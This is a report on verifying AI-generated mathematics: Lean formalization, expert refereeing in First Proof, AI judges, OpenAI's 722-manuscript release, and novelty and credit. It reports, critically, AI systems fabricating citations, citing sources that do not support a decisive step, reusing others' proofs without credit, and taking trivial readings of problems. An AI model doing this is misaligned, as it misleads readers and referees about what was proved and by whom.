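Formalization errors distort results more on lists of hard problems than on lists of easy ones. As Adamczewski points out, a misformalized conjecture is likely to be easier to resolve than a correct one. Suppose 3 statements out of 100 are wrong and a model solves all three. If it also solves 30% of the 97 correct ones, it has 29 real successes and 3 spurious ones, so about 9% of its successes are spurious. If it solves only 3% of the correct ones, it has about 3 real successes, and about half of its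 successes are spurious. The hardest problems therefore need the most careful statements.

Adamczewski argues that OEIS Open can still be used to compare models despite its misformalizations, because they probably help all models about equally. That is a fair argument for a ranking, but someone who claims that a system has solved a particular open problem can't rely on it.

### Reviewing a formal statement

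A thorough review, ideally before any system attempts the problem, would go roughly as follows.

1. Read every definition that the statement depends on, including those in Mathlib. Pay attention to the order of "for all" and "there exists", to the type of each number, and to operations such as division and subtraction that behave unusually in Lean. Authors can also define their own notation in Lean, so a familiar symbol may not have its familiar meaning.
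2. Test the definitions on small cases. For problem 1, Lean should confirm that {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have distinct sums and that {1, 2, 3} does not, because 1 + 2 = 3. Include the cases that people forget, such as zero, the empty set and a graph with no links.
3. Prove some easy consequences. The counting argument shows that a set with distinct sums satisfies 2ⁿ ≤ nN + 1. If this can't be proved from the formal definition, the definition is probably wrong.
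4. Try to break the statement cheaply. Give a model a few dollars to prove or disprove it. If a famous conjecture falls in five minutes, the likeliest explanation is a mistake in the Lean text.
5. Have someone who hasn't seen the original question translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language, and compare the two.
6. Ask a specialist to sign off. This should be someone who knows the earlier partial results and what would count as an answer. If the specialist doesn't read Lean, they can work from the translation in step 5 with a Lean user beside them.

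Publishing the statement in advance lets more people check it for mistakes. Anyone can inspect Google DeepMind's open library, the source of most of the FrontierMath Erdős statements, although Bloom still had to choose among several versions of some problems.

The formal statement is also worth rechecking after a proof succeeds. When Bloom worked out what Astra's proofs do and wrote informal accounts of them, he also checked the statements independently, since an argument that exploits a mistake in the wording would stand out. His account of problem 74 also includes a specific limit, missing from the formal theorem, on the number of removed links for which three colours suffice. The argument seems to give a limit of roughly log n/log log n for a piece with n points, which mathematicians will want to know.

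### What formal checking can't yet cover, and what it costs

Mathlib's definitions are enough to state many questions in number theory and combinatorics, which is one reason Erdős problems are popular for these tests. Formal checking doesn't cover requests to find a useful definition or explain why a pattern occurs. A person also has to judge the answer when a question leaves a blank to be filled in.

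When a proof relies on a large computation, Lean can run the Calculation as fast compiled code and accept the result, but then the proof depends on the compiler as well as the kernel. According to the Lean manual, tools such as Comparator can't check these proofs, and both OEIS Open and FrontierMath Erdős reject them. The solver has to find a version of the calculation that the kernel can carry out itself, which may be far slower.

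Writing the formal proof is the most laborious part of checking a proof by machine. The formalization of the unit distance disproof, at about 67,000 lines for each page of the original argument, is an extreme case because it required a deep result that Mathlib lacked. If that result enters the library, later proofs can use it without anyone having to formalize it again. AI systems now do much of this writing, so the cost is partly for computing and should fall.

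Reading the statement takes comparatively little time, perhaps a few hours for a specialist if the problem is simple, but it is the hardest part to speed up. If an AI company publishes hundreds of formal proofs at once, computers can check them all in an afternoon, but only a few people in the world may be able to tell whether a given statement matches the question researchers in the field wanted answered.

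## Judging proofs written in ordinary language

AI systems, like people, write most of their proofs in ordinary language. Fewer than half of the results that OpenAI published in October 2026 came with a Lean proof, and someone has to read the others. Specialists are the most trusted readers, but they are few and can need days to check a proof that a model wrote in hours. Language models can also judge thousands of proofs in a day, but they accept some wrong ones.

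### Human referees: First Proof

The best evidence on how experts judge AI proofs comes from First Proof. Its problems have been solved but not published, so the examiners know the solutions but a system can't look them up.

For the first round, in February 2026, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posted ten questions and briefly kept the answers encrypted. Anyone could try the questions, and nobody formally graded the attempts. The organisers had also tried public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, these confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct. OpenAI ran an unreleased model and thought five or six of its proofs were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six.

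*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how the organisers made the second round a proper benchmark. Each contributor supplied a complete proof of at most eight pages and wrote down beforehand how new and difficult it was. Contributors also tried their questions on leading models for up to 30 minutes. This eliminated two candidate questions because the models found published results that more or less settled them. An outside expert then checked each human proof.

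The organisers themselves ran four systems on the final ten problems, with one attempt each, a 24-hour limit and no human input. One was GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three, built by academic teams, were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to plan, draft and check a proof.

The 39 submissions carried animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so that the 30 referees didn't know which system had written each one. The referees chose between four grades, and the important boundary was between minor and major revisions. A proof with a gap still passed if the referee judged that the fix would be so obvious to a competent mathematician that nobody would need to check it. A correct proof passed even if it was badly written.

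| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (nine submissions) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, and 17 of the 39 submissions (44%) passed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work on formal mathematics, warns against reading the seven as a 70% score because it combines the results of four systems. The best single system passed six. Momus's result may be too low, since its developers reported technical faults that corrupted the run.

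#### What the referees complained about

The systems' citations were often bad enough to get a human author into trouble. Problem 2 was a variant of an old question about how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width. Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem, had recently solved the original. Three systems passed by adapting his proof without properly crediting it. ProofCouncil reused his terminology and labels without mentioning his paper, which the referees thought would probably mean immediate rejection at a journal. It still passed under First Proof's rules because the mathematics was correct.

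False citations did more damage when the proof depended on them. On problem 4, GPT-5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and the one the model invented was essentially the statement it had to prove.

A mistake on problem 5 was harder to see. The question was whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern. GPT-5.5 Pro cited a result as if it held for every starting state, but it holds only for *almost* every one. Although the exceptions have total probability zero, they were the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would struggle to find the error.

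As in these cases, the referees repeatedly found that the systems explained the routine parts meticulously but gave little detail for the hardest step, often only a phrase like "standard arguments" or a reference. One proof even justified (d−1)−b = d−b−1. By a count of the editors' summaries, at least eight of the 22 failed submissions relied for the decisive step on a source that didn't contain or didn't support the claim.

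Even specialists sometimes disagreed about how bad a gap was. On problem 8, referees debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's submission or ask for major revisions. The proof relied on an unpublished "fact" that they thought was probably true, and they spent a long time working out how one might prove it.

#### Penalties for wrong answers

For the third round, in October 2026, the organisers tried to discourage bad submissions. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with zero for a problem the system left out. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, a system with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so it should submit only when p is above one half.

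ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra among other models, got nine of ten problems right. Proofs with small, easily corrected errors counted as right. Astra alone got seven, a harness called MerLean got four, and Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, got none. Anthropic's Siege declined five problems and got three of the other five right. That rate is no better than Astra's seven out of ten, so in this small sample, declining problems didn't make the proofs Siege submitted more reliable.

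First Proof (2026) reports that citations had improved, but the referees found them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. Exposition remained weak, with a third of ProofCouncil's answers scoring below zero. The problems and the scoring both changed between rounds, so the jump from six to nine can't be attributed to progress alone.

#### What grading costs

First Proof has not published the total cost of grading. It gave each second-round referee what it calls modest research funding, partly from donations by companies whose systems it considered testing. Those donations don't pay the editors. If all thirty referees worked through both days of the June meeting, they spent a total of 60 days on 39 submissions of at most 12 pages each, or about a day and a half per submission.

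GPT-5.5 Pro's proofs had cost about $12 each, and in October Astra's ten cost $36 in total. At these prices, a laboratory can generate more proofs in an afternoon than a whole research field could referee in a year. Better systems don't fully solve this, because a correct proof takes at least as long to check as one with an early error.

### AI models as judges

#### OpenProblemBench

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used only language models as judges. It collected 82 questions left open in the literature, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics, and had seven models submit one solution to each. Four models then each reviewed all 574 submissions without reference solutions, producing 2,296 reviews. Each judge listed what a complete answer would have to establish and checked the decisive steps. Judges could repeat calculations but were told not to fill in missing lemmas.

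GPT-6 Astra did best, with a mean judged solve rate of 14.0%. The four judges accepted 15, 13, 9 and 9 of its 82 submissions. Only eight were accepted by all four, and seven of those were for physics problems. Li and colleagues suggest that the mathematics half was harder because it contained broad, old conjectures, such as Goldbach's from 1742.

Adding up their counts by judge shows something odd:

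| Judge | Accepted from GPT-6 Astra (of 82) | Accepted from GPT-5.6 Sol (of 82) | Accepted from the five other models (of 410) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | 5 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 9 | 5 | 22 |

OpenAI's judge was the most generous to OpenAI's models and by far the strictest with everyone else's. It may favour a familiar style of argument, or it may be the best of the four judges, correctly accepting good proofs from Astra that the others misunderstood and catching errors that the others missed in weaker proofs. The counts fit both explanations, and only human experts could determine which is right.

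The judges also disagreed about whether a submission claimed more than it proved, which should be an easier question. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 25 of GLM-5.3-Flash's 82 submissions for overclaiming, while GLM-5.3 flagged 76.

Agreement would be more reassuring if the judges made their mistakes independently. Shared mistakes can produce agreement, as they did when Kimi K3, one of the solvers, wrote a program for a counting problem in physics and a second, brute-force program to test it. The programs agreed because both used the same wrong convention. Li and colleagues accept that their judges may share errors too, and say that agreement alone doesn't show how often the judges are wrong. They recommend having experts review a sample of the submissions without knowing the judges' verdicts.

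#### Comparisons with human graders

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that searched for proofs for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, had a panel of models check them, and submitted the ones the panel accepted. The official graders gave full marks on four problems and one point out of seven on each of the other two. The system's own verifier and a separate jury of models had both credited the two low-scoring proofs.

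One in three accepted proofs was bad. This differs from the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong proofs that a judge accepts. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many wrong proofs the judge rejected. A judge that accepts two of 1,000 wrong proofs has a false acceptance rate of 0.2%, even if those two make up a third of all the proofs it accepts.

First Proof's referee reports can be used to measure the false acceptance rate directly. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the second-round submissions into a test for AI graders. It left out one error-ridden system and kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed, which gave 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones. The design is sensible, but the set is too small to certify a grader. Even a grader that rejected all 13 flawed proofs could have a false acceptance rate as high as 21%, because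 a grader with that rate would still reject all 13 about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.21)¹³ ≈ 0.05). To show that its rate is below 1%, a grader would have to reject about 300 flawed proofs without a mistake. Dropping the disputed proofs probably also makes the test easier than real refereeing.

Some AI grading checks the final answer without examining the proof. *Continual Graph Memory* had a language model compare its system's results with the published answers, and states that this is not a review of the proofs. A match is informative when the answer is a complicated formula, but less so for a yes-or-no question such as "is this space contractible?", from one First Proof problem, because a guess would match half the time.

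### Why a good judge can accept mostly wrong proofs

Suppose that 3% of submissions are correct, roughly Astra's success rate on the Erdős conjectures. A judge accepts every correct proof and only 5% of the wrong ones, which sounds excellent. Out of all submissions, the judge accepts

- 0.03 × 1 = 0.030 that are correct, and
- 0.97 × 0.05 = 0.0485 that are wrong.

Only 38% of the accepted proofs (0.030/0.0785) are correct. The judge accepts a small share of the wrong proofs, but there are 32 times as many wrong proofs as correct ones.

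In general, if a fraction p of submissions are correct and the judge accepts all of those and a fraction f of the rest, the share of accepted proofs that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

| Submissions that are correct | Wrong proofs that the judge accepts | Accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 38% |
| 3% | 1% | 76% |
| 3% | 0.1% | 97% |
| 44% | 5% | 94% |

The last row uses the pass rate from First Proof's second round. At that rate, the same judge would do quite well, even though it is useless for certifying solutions to hard open problems. An AI grader's accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know how hard the problems were for the systems that attempted them.

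Adding a second judge helps most if the two judges' errors are unrelated. If each accepts 5% of wrong proofs, both accept only 0.25% of them, and the share of accepted proofs that are correct rises from 38% with one judge to 93% with two. But if the second judge also accepts 60% of the wrong proofs that fooled the first, the share rises only to 51%. In the Olympiad case, the second set of models gave credit to both bad proofs, which is a reason to expect a result closer to 51%.

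A wrong proof is more likely to get past a judge when a system searches through many attempts. Suppose a system that can't solve a problem writes 20 wrong proofs and submits any that its judge accepts. If the judge has an independent 5% chance of accepting each, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An examiner who sees only the final submission wouldn't know about the ones the judge rejected.

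A model that accepts 5% of incorrect proofs is too unreliable to certify a theorem, but it can still help decide which proofs a person should read next. If 30 of 1,000 submissions were correct and the model accepted all 30, it would leave about 79 proofs for people to read. At a day and a half each, that would take about 118 days of expert time instead of 1,500. Real judges also reject some correct proofs, so some would be lost in this screening.

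### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026 strained the refereeing system far more than First Proof had. They came from OpenAI's run on about 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that the manuscripts credit "OpenAI" and name no human authors.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, analysed the release four days later. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which are sometimes quick to check, and most of the others were general proofs. About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof, which would be roughly 156 of 372. That is more than the 127 in the Hindustan Times report, possibly because OpenAI kept adding formalizations.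 Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original questions.

OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that those without a Lean proof might contain errors. A company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

#### Corrections

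OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. One contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. The company revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and an outdated citation among the changes. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal in research mathematics.

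Accounts differ on who found the problems. OpenAI says it found them in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, says OpenAI withdrew the three after experts detected a significant error. The same article, dated 29 November, still counts three withdrawals and doesn't state how many results specialists have confirmed.

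Together the withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the 722. This isn't an error rate, because it includes only errors that someone had found and acted on by the second day, when most of the manuscripts had not yet had an outside reader. There have been few withdrawals since, which could mean that the remaining proofs are good or that few people have finished reading them.

#### What specialists made of it

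Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries most about the half without Lean proofs. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era and rated it above the model's Navier–Stokes result from the previous month. Frank Calegari, a number theorist, called one result a strong intermediate step that no one had imagined proving without the full Riemann hypothesis.

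Others objected to the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a senior colleague couldn't understand the paper on a problem he had long found interesting, and would have rejected it if a journal had sent it to him. However, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

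Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results. According to Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, the model's output described the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Lee didn't treat this as proof of an error, and doing so would be a mistake, because a model that has learned that amazing claims are usually false will also classify a true one as false.

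These opinions conflict less than they seem to, because Sutherland and Douglas are mainly talking about whether the theorems are true and important, while Bauerschmidt and Lee's colleague are talking about whether anyone can read the proofs. First Proof's grading rule separates correctness from fitness for publication because a correct proof can still deserve rejection by a journal. But an unreadable proof is harder to verify, so with poor writing it takes longer to find out whether Sutherland's optimism is justified.

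Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his own area of number theory. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified, well below the release's 42% average, so readers can't assume that rate holds in every field. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. This is good advice and would have taken OpenAI little effort. Even the list of abstracts runs to about 40 pages, which Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found overwhelming.

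The Association for Human Mathematics objected most strongly. It called publishing more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. If specialists agree to this request, the unformalized results will take even longer to check.

At First Proof's pace, one careful reading of each of the roughly 216 results without a Lean proof would take about 320 expert-days. The true figure must be much higher, because First Proof capped submissions at 12 pages and some of these papers are far longer. Few people are qualified to read any given paper.

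### What to read first

When proofs arrive faster than people can read them, the order of checking matters. *Bolzano* (2026), for example, describes a system that attempted 420 open problems from papers at STOC 2026, a theoretical computer science conference, with a fixed budget for each. It produced 41 promising answers, but the developers reported only four as solved because they had carefully checked only those four and the source papers' authors had verified them. The other 37 may be correct, but leaving them out of the count kept unchecked claims from passing as results.

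The following order combines that approach with what First Proof's referees learned.

1. **Set aside the results with formal proofs.** For these, a specialist only needs to read the statement and its definitions.

2. **Find out which results depend on which.** OpenAI's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation has a solution in fractions, is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release. Nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers had an independent 80% chance of being correct, the whole argument would stand with probability 0.8³, or 51%. A specialist should start with the two supporting papers, because an error in either would save reading the other 62 pages. The sign error that brought down three manuscripts at once shows the same thing on a smaller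 scale.

3. **Compare the theorem with the question.** This often takes minutes. Among the submissions that failed in First Proof's second round, some proved a weaker theorem than the one posed, and others tried to prove the opposite of the right answer.

4. **Find the hardest step and look up every source it cites.** Suppose this takes an hour and a full reading takes 12. If it catches eight wrong proofs out of 22, as it might have done in First Proof, then for 100 submissions with three correct ones it costs 100 hours and saves about 420. The reader should be suspicious if a long proof becomes brief exactly where the problem is difficult.

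5. **Use AI judges to sort the rest.** Ask each judge for a specific fault, such as a false lemma with a counterexample, since a person can check that quickly whatever the judge's overall reliability. Mix in some proofs that experts have already marked, right and wrong, to measure how often the judge errs on this kind of material. Choose models from different companies, and don't count their agreement as independent confirmation.

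6. **Give the survivors to at least two specialists.** Start with the results that other people most want to use and that take the least time to read. Tell the referees to stop at the first gap they can't readily fix and to write down where it is, so that the next reader doesn't have to find it again.

7. **Read a few of the rejected proofs as well, chosen at random.** Otherwise nobody will notice if the judges are throwing out correct proofs because they are unusual.

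8. **Publish the status of every result.** A reader should be able to see whether a computer has checked it, whether a named person has read it, which version they read and whether anything it depends on has since changed. For most of a large release, the honest entry will be "unread" for a long time.

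## Finding out whether the result is new and how much people helped

A proof can pass every check described so far and still be weak evidence of the system's reasoning ability. Someone may have published the same argument decades ago, or a mathematician may have put the main idea into the prompt. Lean can't detect either problem, and a referee who checks only the logic may miss them.

### Ten "open" problems with published solutions

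In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this a misrepresentation. He marked a problem as open on his site if he didn't know of a paper that solved it, and GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about. Weil deleted the post.

A month later, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) described the same work accurately, as finding published solutions to ten problems and published partial progress on ten others. This was useful because Erdős scattered his questions across many sources, and mathematicians had wasted effort on some that others had already answered. But the work was evidence of skill at searching the literature, not of the skill at proving that the announcement had claimed.

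"Open" on a list therefore means only that the curator hasn't found a solution, and one may still exist. On the Erdős list, 685 of the 1,105 problems were marked open at the end of that month. A solution can also be very hard to recognise. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper by Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai answers Erdős problem 1089, and they seem not to have known they had solved it. Searching for Erdős's name would not have turned it up.

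### From copying to a new argument

Contamination is a matter of degree. Adamczewski and Bloom, following Tao, describe a range that runs from reproducing a solution in the training data to recombining known results in ways that would count as legitimate research. These examples go roughly from one end to the other:

- A model finds a published solution and cites it, as GPT-5 did in October 2025.
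- A model proves something that someone has already proved, without knowing or mentioning it. Erdős problem 397 is nearly identical to a question from the 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. People announced an AI solution as new before anyone noticed the match.
- A model applies known methods to a question that had received little attention. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives Erdős problem 728 as an example, which was open but minor.
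- A model uses known tools where the specialists hadn't thought to use them. Three mathematicians had worked out some examples of "eigenweights", constants in a formula from arithmetic geometry, but didn't know how to find all of them. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia found a way, using techniques from algebraic combinatorics that were unfamiliar to them.
- A model finds an argument that surprises the specialists. Nature reports that this happened with Erdős problem 1196, which Liam Price, an amateur with no formal training in mathematics, solved with ChatGPT.

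A theorem can be new even if the method used to prove it isn't, and vice versa. For Erdős problem 281, an AI system found a proof that differs from the one already in the literature, so the proof was new but the theorem wasn't. A literature search can often settle whether a theorem is new, but experts have to judge whether a method is new, which may take them a while. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small tweak of existing methods that everyone had missed may solve even a famously difficult problem.

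It is also hard to tell whether a model remembered a proof or worked it out. Aletheia's developers read its reasoning logs to check that it hadn't taken its solutions directly from the literature. But a model can reproduce a proof it learned in training without any sign in the log, which the developers call "subconscious plagiarism".

Dates give a stronger test. If people first found a solution after the model's training data ended, and the model had no internet access, it can't have copied that solution. Comparing repeated runs also helps a little. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression was that GPT-6 Astra used three distinct arguments across its six disproofs of problem 74, and three across its four proofs of problem 126. A model reciting one memorised proof would probably have given the same argument each time. Astra's two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same, but this isn't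 evidence of copying, since there may be only one natural way to disprove it.

### What happened to 700 Erdős problems

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give the most complete count of how many apparent solutions turn out to be new. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia drafts a solution, looks for flaws in it and revises it, until its own verifier approves the result or it runs out of attempts. Mathematicians then checked the answers it returned. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, report these numbers:

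| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia returned as potentially correct | 212 |
| – too ambiguous to mark | 12 |
| – fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| – correct, but not for the question Erdős intended | 50 |
| – correct, for the intended question | 13 |

The 13 correct answers to the intended questions break down further:

| Type of answer | Number |
|---|---|
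| Aletheia found a published solution | 5 |
| Aletheia wrote its own proof, and people later found an earlier one | 4 |
| New solution to one part of a problem | 2 |
| New solution to a whole problem | 2 |

So a company could truthfully have announced 63 correct solutions to open Erdős problems, when only four were new. Fifty of the 63 answered the wrong question, most of them by relying on a reading that made the problem trivial. The model tended to choose the easiest interpretation, even when an expert would see at once that Erdős hadn't meant it.

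The number of new solutions also fell as people kept looking for earlier ones. The version of the case study from 5 February 2026 lists five new solutions and eight already in the literature, while the paper dated 10 February lists four new and nine existing ones. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty. Other people had independently obtained 4 of the 13 answers before the results came out, including one of the two complete new solutions.

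#### Why the successes were mostly old

At least nine of the 700 problems (1.3%) already had solutions in the literature, but those nine made up 69% of the 13 successes. Problems that are easy for a model are more likely to have been solved already by a person, and the model may also have learned from those solutions. Most of a system's successes can therefore be old results even when almost all the problems are correctly listed as open.

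When most solutions are old, finding no match in a literature search is weaker evidence that a result is new. Suppose that 9 of every 13 solutions are old, as here, and that a search catches 80% of the old ones. It misses 1.8 of the 9 on average. Together with the 4 new solutions, that leaves 5.8 that appear new, and about 31% of them (1.8/5.8) are old.

The risk of missing an earlier solution is much smaller for famous problems. Many papers discuss the unit distance conjecture, so at least one specialist would probably have noticed a solution. Even for the Erdős problems, the share of old solutions has probably fallen since December 2025, because people and models have searched the list thoroughly. Aletheia's success rate is also out of date, since later models are much stronger.

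### Where people help

Human help can enter at several points, and some of them leave no trace in the finished proof.

- **Choosing the problem.** Aletheia's eigenweights result grew out of a wider test on research problems, most of which produced no autonomous progress. Knowing which problems suit a model is a skill in itself. *AutoMath*, the program behind *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026), instead searches for open problems on its own and keeps a record of each attempt, though its user can still set the terms.
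- **Giving hints in the prompt.** A user may suggest a lemma, name a technique or just say that a proof exists. Even "find a counterexample" tells the model which way the answer goes. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, recommend asking for a proof or a refutation at the same time, which removes that hint.
- **Selecting among runs.** Only 13 of Aletheia's 200 gradable answers were correct and on topic. The mathematicians who found those 13 did work that a solitary user with one answer would also have had to do.
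- **Moving ideas between runs.** Ernest Ryu did this in his 2025 sessions with ChatGPT. Each run may look autonomous, but a person has decided which ideas survive.
- **Repairing the write-up.** Fixing a typo doesn't change who found the proof. Filling a gap at the hardest step does, and a claimant may describe both as "minor edits".

Companies have an obvious reason to understate how much people helped. Feng and colleagues point out that mathematicians can have a reason too, because giving AI more credit for their own work brings them publicity. So a mathematician's statement that "the AI did everything" is better evidence if the prompts are also available.

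### Levels of autonomy and significance

Feng and colleagues propose rating each result on two scales, loosely modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars. The first has three levels of autonomy:

- **H, primarily human:** people supply the core mathematics, and AI helps with things like literature searches and routine proofs.
- **C, collaboration:** people and AI both make essential contributions.
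- **A, essentially autonomous:** AI produces the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

The second rates how significant the result is, regardless of who found it:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty, suitable for an Olympiad or a PhD exercise |
| 1 | New, but not enough for a research paper |
| 2 | Publishable in a reputable research journal |
| 3 | A major advance, at the level of the top five general journals |
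| 4 | A landmark of generational importance, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

They rate the eigenweights paper A2. A person asked Aletheia for the constants in three families of cases, one after another, and it gave a fully correct solution each time. People also wrote the paper, but all the mathematical content came from the model.

A paper by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo, rated C2, is about sets of points in a network with no two points linked, which physicists use to model gas molecules that repel one another. Gemini Deep Think proved a first inequality in full. For a harder version with two types of molecule, Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas, and Lee and Seo worked out the details. In some places they kept only the model's statements and found their own proofs. AI provided the strategy and people did the technical work, which is the reverse of what many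 people would expect. A record of the collaboration matters because a reader of the finished paper could easily have guessed the opposite.

Separating the scales makes announcements easier to judge. Feng and colleagues rate three of their four new Erdős results A0 and the fourth A1, though "AI autonomously solves four open problems" would sound like a major advance. They warn against reading A2 as a sign that AI has caught up with mathematicians, because level 2 covers most papers mathematicians write, from very minor to extremely influential ones. In February 2026 they claimed no results at level 3 or 4.

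The autonomy scale doesn't account for selection, which is an important gap. A result can earn an A even if people singled out the one problem the system solved among hundreds it didn't, or picked the proof from hundreds of bad ones. "A2, one success in 50 problems, best of 20 runs" would be more informative than "A2" alone. The developers also rated their own results, and the eigenweights paper's author helped lead the Aletheia project. The ratings may still be right, but an outside specialist should confirm them.

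### What claimants disclose

Feng and colleagues also publish a "Human-AI Interaction card" for three of their papers. It lists in order what people asked, what the model returned and what people did with it, and links to the raw prompts and outputs. Their card for a generalisation of Erdős problem 1051 shows people and AI building on each other's ideas. Aletheia solved the original problem. A person then stated and proved a broader version and asked for a further generalisation. Gemini proposed one without a rigorous proof, and people extended and proved it. Without the card, someone could have described the result as either an AI discovery or a human paper with a little AI help.

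#### The Advisory Group's recommendations

Mathematicians have since asked for more than a record of prompts. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) formed in September 2026, after OpenAI approached some of its members about an advisory board and they set up an independent group instead. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says members receive no money and face no limits on what they say in public beyond ordinary confidentiality. The group can advise companies but can't make decisions for them.

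On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. This gave the group, AGMAI, an urgent first task. It asked mathematicians how a company should release such results and received over 600 replies.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026) opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. Its other recommendations are for companies that do so anyway, and the first principle is that they should release significant results responsibly. AGMAI judges a release by the existing norms of mathematics, which expect authors to understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. After a major advance, authors also usually give talks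 and answer their colleagues' questions. With AI, someone can publish a proof without being able to do any of these things, and AGMAI wants human understanding to remain part of a responsible release.

Agreeing to the request to stop testing on proprietary models would make claims easier to check. If outsiders can use the model, they can enter the published prompt and see whether it works again. Otherwise, they have to trust the company about hints and discarded runs. But if companies published no results from their secret models, mathematicians would get less warning of what the next model can do, and OpenAI said it wanted to help the field prepare.

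#### What companies have released

Google DeepMind's releases do fairly well on disclosure. The Erdős case study gives the number of problems attempted and what happened to every answer, and human authors take responsibility for the papers. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) again includes interaction cards. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), on AlphaProof Nexus, also gives the number of problems attempted and roughly what each one cost. But DeepMind developed and tested these agents in-house, which AGMAI objects to.

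OpenAI's September announcement gave almost none of the information needed to judge its claim. The 722 manuscripts the company released a week after AGMAI's recommendations were a large improvement, because specialists could at least read the proofs. The company also disclosed how many problems it had tried, though not which ones it had failed to solve. By AGMAI's standard, the main weakness is that the manuscripts name no human authors, so a reader with a question about a proof doesn't know who, if anyone, understands it.

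Other mathematicians had raised similar complaints months earlier. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* criticises companies for announcing results in press releases and blog posts without the information needed to evaluate them. It also objects to reports that undervalue the earlier human work that these tools depend on. The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose their own use of AI as well, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*.

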